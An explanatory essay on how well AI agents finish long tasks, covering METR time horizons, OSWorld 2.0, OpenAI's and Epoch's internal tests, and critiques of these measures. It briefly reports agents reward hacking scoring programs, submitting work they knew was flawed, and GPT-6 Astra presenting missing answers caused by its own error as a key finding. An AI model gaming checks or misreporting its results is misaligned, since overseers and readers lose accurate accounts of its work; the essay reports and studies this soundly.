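A longer task can also make the same step harder. Zhao gave the small open model Qwen3-8B chains of simple calculations, each using the previous result. Every 24-step chain was also the first half of a 48-step chain. In 800 attempts at each length, the model got the first 24 steps right 87% of the time in the short version and 72% in the long one. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often when the chain grew from 48 to 96 steps. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao restarted Qwen3-8B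 at step 25 with the correct intermediate result, its error rate returned to about the level of the short task. Neither model was working as an agent, but the result suggests that splitting a long job into shorter ones and checking each result could make agents more accurate.

The calculation experiment also complicates the dispute about failure rates. In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence that failure rates fall within a task, and some evidence that they rise for the strongest models. That reading assumes that the beginning of a long task is as easy as a short task, but the experiment shows that this can be false.

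### Longer tasks on a computer

*AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on computer tasks made by joining one to six small subtasks. OpenAI's o4-mini, without a scaffold for planning or checking its work, succeeded on 18% of the shortest tasks and 4% of the longest, compared with 70% for people on the longest. GPT-5.1 with such a scaffold fell from 62% to 14%. If it had an independent 62% chance of completing each subtask, it would complete six in a row about 6% of the time. The observed 14% fits the idea that failures cluster, but that is only seven successes in 50 tasks. Success was also judged by an AI grader, which agreed with people only 88% of the time in a check.

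*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, tests newer agents on 108 longer tasks, which would take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim travel expenses by reading the company's rules, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges and filling in an old-fashioned web form. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the agent has to claim.

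GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that would take 137 to 163 minutes, or any of the longer ones. Each group contains only some of the 108 tasks, so a model that completed none in a group could still have a low but nonzero success rate on tasks of that length. The step limit doesn't explain GPT-5.5's failures, since it completed about 13% of all tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps.

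The agents already failed most of the shorter tasks, so length isn't the only obstacle. Of the tasks a person would finish in under half an hour, 44% were hard for agents, meaning that agents averaged less than 30% of the available points. In a hotel booking task, for example, a pop-up advertisement moves around the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but an agent that works from screenshots clicks where the close button used to be. One step like this can have a far lower success rate than the hundreds of steps around it.

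Newer models have done better. When the benchmark launched in June 2026, the top model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of tasks in full. According to Steel, a company that tracks benchmark results, Claude Opus 5 later completed 31.4% in a run by Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, and Meta reported 32.0% for its Muse Spark 1.3. Anthropic's own figures, which the software company Vellum reproduces, are 39.6% for Opus 5 and 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading, so these two aren't directly comparable with the rest. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but that score includes partial credit for unfinished tasks.

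Steel's list has no result for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and it doesn't break scores down by task length. The score of zero on the longest tasks therefore applies to the models of June 2026. Later models complete many more tasks overall, and some of those may be among the longest.

### Repairing mistakes

In the pⁿ model every error is fatal, but agents can notice and correct some errors. If an agent repairs a share r of its failed steps, the chance that a step ends up correct rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. With p at 0.99 and r at 0.9, that chance is 0.999. An agent that repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes can therefore finish tasks ten times as long, even if it makes mistakes just as often. This only works when the agent can still fix the error, as it can with a faulty line of code but not with an email it has already sent.

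Agents have varied widely in their ability to recover from mistakes. In *AgentSynth*, agents that got stuck tended to repeat the failed action, such as clicking the same wrong spot. METR's 2025 paper found that newer models were much better than an older version of GPT-4 at adapting after a mistake. In *OSWorld 2.0*, recovery and repair took up less than 7% of every model's activity. Most of the tasks ended in failure, and agents sometimes noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway, so the low figure probably doesn't just mean there was little to repair.

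### Judging agents from short exchanges

Someone who has seen an agent only on short tasks can overestimate or underestimate what it can do on longer ones. Claude Fable 5 succeeded 86.0% of the time on OSWorld-Verified, an older benchmark whose tasks take a person about two minutes, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Anthropic reports that the same model fully completed 36.1% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. A person who expected the first success rate on *OSWorld 2.0* would have overestimated the model by about 50 percentage points.

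The pⁿ model would have predicted too low a success rate. The median task in *OSWorld 2.0* takes a person about 48 times as long, and 0.86⁴⁸ is less than 0.1%. The newer benchmark needs about ten times as many agent steps, and using that ratio instead gives roughly 20%. Both predictions are well below the actual 36%, though this isn't a clean test of the model because the tasks differ in more than length.

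Improvement is also hard to notice in short exchanges. Suppose someone asks a model 20 questions a month. At 99% accuracy, there is an 82% chance that all 20 answers are right, and at 99.9% the chance is 98%. Most months would look the same before and after an upgrade from 99% to 99.9%, even though the newer model might finish tasks ten times as long. The user would need to ask several hundred questions to tell the two models apart with much confidence.

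A user who finds an error may still draw the wrong conclusion from it. One wrong answer in a hundred is a fair estimate of the model's error rate in chat, but it doesn't measure how many of those errors an agent would have fixed by testing its own work before anyone saw them.

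## Measuring agents by the length of task they can finish

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human, which puts agents that manage two-minute tasks and agents that manage two-hour tasks on the same scale. An agent's 50% horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. A later version of the paper has "Software" in its title.

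Lee calls METR's plot of these horizons the most famous chart in AI. It appeals partly because it measures ability in hours of human work instead of exam points. The method also helps in comparing beliefs with results, because it predicts a success rate for a task of any length.

### Timing people and testing agents

METR's original set had 170 tasks. The shortest 66 take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one, the test-taker must pick the shell script from four file names. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take between one minute and about 30 hours and cover software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The other seven are machine learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours each.

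One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.

The instructions and files for each task contain what a newcomer needs, and a program scores the result. The steps of a task must also be connected. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new problem.

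METR then pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5, so a single slow worker has less influence. For the original paper, people made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, 286 succeeded.

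When too few people finish a task, METR falls back on an expert's estimate of its length. It did so for 29% of the 228 tasks in its enlarged 2026 set, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

To test a new model, METR first chooses a scaffold and fixes technical faults on a small set of practice tasks. It then runs the agent six times on every task in a separate test set, with limits on time and the amount of text. Some agents cheat by satisfying the scoring program without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review them and correct the scores. The process takes at least a week or two per model, and METR doesn't test every model. In mid-2026, its list of recent models without a horizon included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

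### Fitting the curve

METR now has a length for every task and a record of how often the agent completed it. It fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to these results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with log₂ h in place of the model's capability and log₂ t in place of the benchmark's difficulty. Because log₂ counts doublings, each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by the same factor. METR gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones, so that a dozen near-identical puzzles can't dominate the fit.

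The published horizons are enough to reconstruct an agent's curve. METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 gave a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, passed on to readers of the forum LessWrong. The calculation for a four-hour task goes as follows:

1. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386.
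2. The 50% horizon of 137 minutes is log₂(137/25) = 2.45 doublings above the 80% horizon.
3. The slope β is therefore 1.386 / 2.45, or about 0.565.
4. A four-hour task is log₂(240/137) = 0.81 doublings above the 50% horizon.
5. The predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + e^(0.565 × 0.81)), or about 39%.

For an agent with a horizon of a little over two hours, the same curve predicts a success rate of 66% on one-hour tasks and 26% on eight-hour tasks, so there is no sharp boundary between what the agent can and can't do. Ord's half-life model would give 30% at four hours.

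The method does not explain why agents fail on longer tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied it to mathematical programming puzzles, describes the logistic curve as a convenient form. A curve based on exponential decay ranked the models in much the same order and gave similar horizons.

Nguyen and Fithian found that giving all models the same slope predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's separate slopes. They also found that tasks get only slightly harder for AI as the human time rises from about 2 to 30 minutes, so a rise in the horizon from 4 to 15 minutes may be a small gain. The human timings could be part of the reason. When METR watched recordings of people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, which makes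 a task longer without making it much harder for AI.

Many employers would care more about a 99% horizon than a 50% one. Based on GPT-5's curve, its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish such figures, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. For example, if 1 task in 100 had a faulty scoring program, even a perfect agent would only just reach 99%.

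### From one hour to 27

In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour. The table shows how METR's estimates rose over the rest of that year, on both the original tasks and the enlarged set it introduced in January 2026. The figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Range for 1.1 |
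|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 60 min | 32–106 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min | 121 min | 74–201 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min | 214 min | 117–480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min | 320 min | 170–729 min |

For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, a scoring program had errors or the task was easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the first GPT-4's fell by 35%, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which means the speed of progress on this chart depends partly on which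 tasks METR includes.

METR also switched to different testing software, which had a smaller effect. On the original tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, but both changes were within the margin of error. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which is probably why Lee's figure for GPT-5, published a month later, is three hours rather than three and a half. Anyone comparing two horizons should therefore check that they come from the same version.

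By then the tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models precisely, which is why the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was so uncertain. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take a person up to 4 minutes and 94% of those that take between 16 minutes and about an hour, according to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. With so few failures, those tasks provide very little evidence of whether its horizon is 10 hours or 40. The estimate therefore depends mainly on the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only 5 of these and estimated the lengths of the other 26. A few more successes or failures on these tasks, or different length estimates for a few of them, could move a horizon by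 many hours.

Longer tasks would solve the problem, but they are expensive to calibrate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

In November 2026, METR published results on new, harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). On the tasks with checkable answers, the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours. The time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

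At that pace, the horizon grows tenfold every year. The original paper found a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025, which multiplies the horizon by 3.3 each year. At the slower pace, a horizon of one hour in March 2025 would not have reached 27 hours until around the end of 2027. The two endpoints alone imply a doubling time of about 4.2 months, a little longer than METR's figure, but the endpoints were measured on different sets of tasks.

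The faster growth may not extend to all kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes it easy to train models on them by reinforcement learning.

### What a 27-hour horizon means

A 27-hour horizon means that a person would need 27 hours for the task, not that the agent works that long. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR explains that agents often write a program in one go where a person would build it in stages, and that they have to look up fewer things.

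A 27-hour time horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do half of everything a person does in 27 hours, because METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several powers of ten. The time a task takes a person also isn't always a good guide to how hard it is for a machine. Ord points out that AI systems still fail some simple spatial puzzles that people solve in moments, but can quickly do some jobs that would take a person an extremely long time.

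Task length here means the time a skilled newcomer to the project, such as a freelance contractor, would need. An experienced insider would need much less. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a small set of real repairs to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If the same ratio applied to the November 2026 tasks, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to 1.5 to 5.4 hours of an insider's work. A manager who reads it as more than three days of an employee's time could be overestimating the agent many times over.

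An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks near its horizon may pass some of them every time and fail others every time. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks near the original estimate of its horizon, which take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. That pattern scores at least 0.67 out of 1 on Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measure. Someone who sees GPT-5 fail one two-hour task therefore learns little about whether it would succeed at another.

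### Whether the human times are right

The hours on METR's chart depend on the people METR timed. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they were far too few and too unrepresentative. Each HCAST task in the original set had about three successful human attempts, and METR recruited participants mainly through its employees' professional networks. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, including one for the fastest person on each task. Witkin argues that because only one person could win that bonus, most participants earned more by working slowly. Most also lacked the background knowledge of someone who does the same work as a job.

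METR agrees that its times are probably longer than an expert would need in everyday work, because the participants had so little context. It says the agents lack the same context. That makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how many hours of an ordinary employee's work an agent can replace.

Errors in the human times affect the growth rate of the estimated horizons much less than the horizons themselves, provided the errors are proportionally similar for short and long tasks. If every human time were five times too long, a 27-hour horizon would really be 5.4 hours, but the doubling time would stay the same. Models would reach any given horizon about eight months later than METR's chart shows.

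*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is about four months of progress at the current pace. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, so at least one flaw in the method makes agents look less capable than they are.

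Witkin replies that the errors may well differ between short and long tasks. Specialists can't save much time on a 30-second task, but they might finish a 27-hour task in a fraction of the time. If, in an extreme case, the one-hour times were accurate and the 27-hour times were five times too long, the horizon would have grown from 1 hour to 5.4 hours in 20 months. That is a doubling time of about eight months, roughly twice what the original endpoints imply.

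There is no evidence that the errors are that lopsided, but the available data can't rule it out. ErnestScribbler suggests a related bias, that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. This hasn't been tested, but ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check it. Witkin's objection is a good reason not to take the number of hours literally. But the doubling time changed little in the reanalysis, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the chart.

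Witkin also suspects contamination. About a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. Kwa and colleagues kept most of their task descriptions private to reduce this risk, but that doesn't help where the solution was already public. If newer models memorised more of the answers, this could distort the trend in measured task length as well as its level.

### Clean tasks and messy work

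Most jobs don't come with complete instructions and a program that marks the result. Kwa and colleagues list several other ways their tasks are easier than real ones. The agent never has to deal with other agents, it seldom has to make limited resources last, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. The files and programs it works on usually change only when the agent changes them.

To find out how much this matters, the researchers scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. Witkin points out that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half, and argues that this should have been the headline result. METR answers that, in the data up to early 2025, success rose at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messy ones. Both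 points can be right, since agents can do worse on messy tasks and still improve on them at a similar rate.

Two other checks supported the trend on more realistic work. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, the horizon doubled faster than on METR's own tasks, although that may be because the people who estimated the repair times set them too low for the easy repairs. On the repairs to METR's own software, agents did about as well as their horizons predicted, as long as the researchers used the contractors' times rather than the maintainers'.

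The scoring method may matter more than the choice of task. An automatic check can confirm that a program gives the right output, but it may overlook confusing code or the lack of an explanation, which would lead a colleague to send the work back. In follow-up work, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole. A claim about the length of task agents can complete is therefore incomplete without specifying who or what judges completion. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the tasks agents can finish in real research work are many times shorter than METR's chart suggests.

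### Tests of judgment

METR's November 2026 update also included open-ended tasks, in which success depends on judgment. These tasks bear on whether AI can take over AI research, which requires deciding which experiments are worth running. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

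The models are getting better at this kind of work. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". That bar must be fairly low if none of the designs was useful. A rating in words can't be turned into a doubling time, so nobody can say whether judgment is improving as fast as coding. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

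## How agents perform on real work

Evidence about ordinary work comes mainly from people who give their own tasks to agents. OpenAI collects such evidence from its research staff, who include project managers and people who build the computing systems. The latest figures are in *Research acceleration* (2026), its November report on how these staff use coding agents.

In October, coding agents working without human help finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

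Success rates varied more by kind of work than by length. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of requests to watch for problems in a training run (the long computation that produces a model), but only 25% of requests to write code for inference and serving (running a finished model and sending its answers to users). The gap was 54 points, compared with 11 points between the two length bands.

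OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily even though the agents fail at more than half of their tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that more than two thirds of the researchers have at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day, and that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, and OpenAI makes the agents it was asking about, but the answer is reasonable if failures waste little time or money.

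Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, spends half an hour checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. At a 46% success rate, the researcher spends about 2.1 hours on average (0.5 + 0.54 × 3), which saves almost 30% of the time. The saving disappears if checking takes longer than about 1.4 hours. Some of OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgment, so checking may not always be quick.

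### How OpenAI estimates success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title, explains how the company measured success earlier in the year. An AI agent classified the outcome of each task a researcher had requested. Task length was an estimate of how long a person would need, whereas METR times people on many of its tasks. OpenAI updated its method for comparing March with October, so some details may have changed.

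In the September data, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. For example, if a fifth of all tasks had uncertain outcomes and agents succeeded on 46% of the rest, their success rate on all tasks could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

The November rates count only tasks that agents finished alone, a stricter standard than many users would apply. OpenAI found in September that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. Counting those tasks therefore more than doubles the success rate. If the same was true in March, when agents finished 13% of these tasks alone, then they finished more than 26% with or without help.

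Researchers also decide what to delegate, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed between March and October. If they only asked agents to monitor training runs or write serving code, switching 43 of every 100 requests from serving code to monitoring would raise the average success rate by 23 points, even if the agents hadn't improved. The success rate in the two-to-four-hour band actually rose by the same amount.

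Success rates can also understate agents' progress, because people may assign harder tasks as the agents improve. OpenAI reports that researchers gave agents longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on.

In either case, the 46% success rate covers only requests that researchers thought were worth making. The rate for all two-to-four-hour tasks in AI research is probably lower, because people still did most of the work that agents are bad at. High-level planning, for example, made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced.

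Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads", which The Rundown AI explains as completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. That share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. The measure gives more weight to tasks that take people longer, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Because it is a share of all work, it doesn't show how often Claude fails at the tasks it is given.

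### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI avoided the delegation problem by choosing the tasks in advance and giving every model the same ones. Its tests, called the Epoch Automation Reports, use work its staff do regularly. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). These included designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, investigating AI data centres and planning research.

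Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch judged the output against a list of requirements for each task, using the standards it applies to its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely leave the task to the model.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. A model that meets 65% of the requirements isn't necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job, because it may have met the easy ones.

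One research task shows how serious a missed requirement can be. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on the length of their replies too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, which would have misled anyone who read only its conclusions. A careful researcher would have raised the limit and rerun the experiment.

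On a design task, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's charts to imitate but still produced a graph too crowded to read easily. Models generally did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgment. Models with downloadable weights struggled even with well-defined tasks.

How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how well agents do it. In another Epoch test, GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games of Slay the Spire, a long strategy video game, at the basic difficulty level. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to win at all. The game has fixed rules and a clear result, while a designer making a chart has to work out what would make it good.

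The October average also leaves out one success. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch had kept the task, given the model 100% for it and weighted all tasks equally, the model's average would have risen only from 65% to about 68%, but the number of tasks it could take over would have risen from zero to one. Dropping tasks once models can do them makes agents look further from replacing people than they are.

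Newer models also fell short of the employee standard in Hong's November test. The tasks were too few, and all came from one research organisation, to estimate a success rate for office work in general. The results are better evidence of how agents go wrong when nobody corrects them.

### Tests across many occupations

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, has tasks from more than 50 industries. The models scored below 25%, according to The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) similarly reports that agents could complete about one task in four.

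Both articles date from July 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so they describe an earlier generation of agents. The one-in-four figure is also an average over very different industries, and results can vary widely around such an average. Even within a single company, OpenAI's figures for two kinds of work were 79% and 25%.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, object to how the Berkeley researchers chose fields to test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), they argue that it is a mistake to select fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. They expect AI to have very uneven effects, and think a test of the best models should concentrate on the fields where those models are most valuable. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, cybersecurity,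 finance and law, and leaves out government and real estate.

That sample is sensible for following progress at the top, but wrong for judging public beliefs about AI and jobs. The claim that agents can't do most people's work applies to government and real estate as well as chip design, so the wide coverage of Agents' Last Exam is an advantage for testing it.

Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests models, published another workplace benchmark in June 2026. Agents rarely met professional standards on it, according to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. The headline implies that readers overestimate agents, the opposite of Karpathy's view two months earlier. Both could be right about different people, since a manager who has just bought an agent may expect far more of it than someone who has never used one.

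Agents scored much lower on an earlier test of paid work, the Remote Labor Index, which a reader cites in a comment below the article by Hong and colleagues. The index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. The best agent completed 2.5% of them to the required standard, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, completed 1.7%. Of the failures, 45.6% were below professional quality and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. The 2026 tests use different tasks, so their higher scores don't measure how much agents have improved.

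### The largest successes

Agents have also finished projects far bigger than any in these tests. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the software developer Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude converted about 535,000 lines of Zig in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, took about three and a half months to rebuild the program that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by the newsletter Engineer's Codex. One engineer led most of the work with a team's support and put the AI bill at about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the same job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

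The third example comes from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, but nobody had written out a complete proof that a computer could check. Anthropic reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) that dozens of Claude agents, directed by one researcher, wrote one in 11 days. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

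A year or two of work for a team of five is roughly 10,000 to 20,000 hours, hundreds of times METR's longest horizon. The GitHub project is still consistent with METR's estimate, because the agents weren't working alone on one indivisible task. People directed them for months, and developers can divide a rewrite into parts and test each part before starting the next.

All three projects also had an unusually clear goal. An engineer who rewrites a program in a new language can run the old and new versions on the same input and compare the results. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from the ones before. This quick, reliable feedback helps agents find and fix their mistakes.

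Checking is harder without a tool like that. On October 6, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, including computer-checkable versions of many proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and affected other work that depended on it, and it revised 14 more manuscripts, according to The Rundown AI.

The Bun port shows that an agent supervised by one engineer can move a half-million-line program to another language. We can't infer from it how often such projects succeed, because developers are much more likely to write about a port that worked than about one they abandoned. If 100 teams each tried a project with a 5% chance of success, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one succeeded. Readers would hear about that team even though most of the others had failed.

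OpenAI's announcements cover both what its agents can do with guidance and how often they succeed without it. In September, it said it had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, its agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. The September claim is more useful to an investor who wants to know what is becoming possible, and the October figure to a researcher deciding whether to leave an agent alone overnight.

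### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

Naam, the technology writer who criticised METR's chart, compares the length of task that agents should be able to finish 80% of the time, judging by benchmarks, with the length they finish 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. The comparison has four steps:

1. Take a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
2. Convert the score into a METR time horizon at 80% success, using the past relationship between the two.
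3. Estimate the 80% horizon for real work from the company's own data. For Google, these come from the published description of its Gemini 4 Argon model.
4. Divide the benchmark horizon by the internal one.

The benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. In a second comparison, Naam estimates that the best models had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than expected from the benchmarks.

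The success rates for OpenAI's two task-length bands allow a rough check. The table's results come from fitting a METR-style curve to each month's pair of rates, with tasks in the two bands treated as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| OpenAI's agents, working alone | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
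| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes and has hardly moved since March, which supports the argument about slow growth. But the 50% horizon more than doubled, at a rate of one doubling every five months, not far from the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues found on METR's tasks. The curve is fitted to only two success rates, and 80% is well outside the range they cover. Still, the size and growth of Naam's gap clearly depend on the choice of 80%.

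One objection is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong starting point for predicting time horizons. Small differences in score have large effects under the older rule, which doubles the horizon for every 5 points. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 by late October, which lengthens its predicted horizon by half. Lee gives it 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, and the horizon predicted from the mathematics score is 2.3 times as long as the one predicted from the software score.

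These errors are too small to explain Naam's result. A 33-fold difference corresponds to about 25 points on the index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the index would have to be off by almost two years of progress to explain the difference. The rule could also be wrong, but it predicted a shorter horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 than METR estimated, and a longer prediction would have made Naam's ratio larger.

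A stronger objection is that some real requests are impossible. A researcher may ask for a result that the data can't provide, or forget to give the agent access to a file. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a success curve as steep as GPT-5's, this makes the 80% horizon 5.5 times shorter but the 50% horizon only 1.5 times shorter. If 19% of requests were impossible, the 80% horizon would be 33 times shorter, and Naam's entire gap at OpenAI would disappear.

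Mistakes by the AI judge would have a similar effect. If the judge were wrong about one in ten successes and one in ten failures, an agent with a true success rate of 87.5% would appear to succeed 80% of the time. A few bad requests and wrong verdicts could therefore greatly shorten the measured 80% horizon, even if the agent were as good as its benchmark results suggest.

Impossible requests explain OpenAI's lower success rates on longer tasks much less well. An agent with METR's 27-hour horizon and GPT-5's slope should finish about 86% of 2.8-hour tasks and 78% of 5.7-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents finished 46% and 35%. To account for that gap, about half of all the requests would have to be impossible, which is unlikely because the researchers making them use agents every day.

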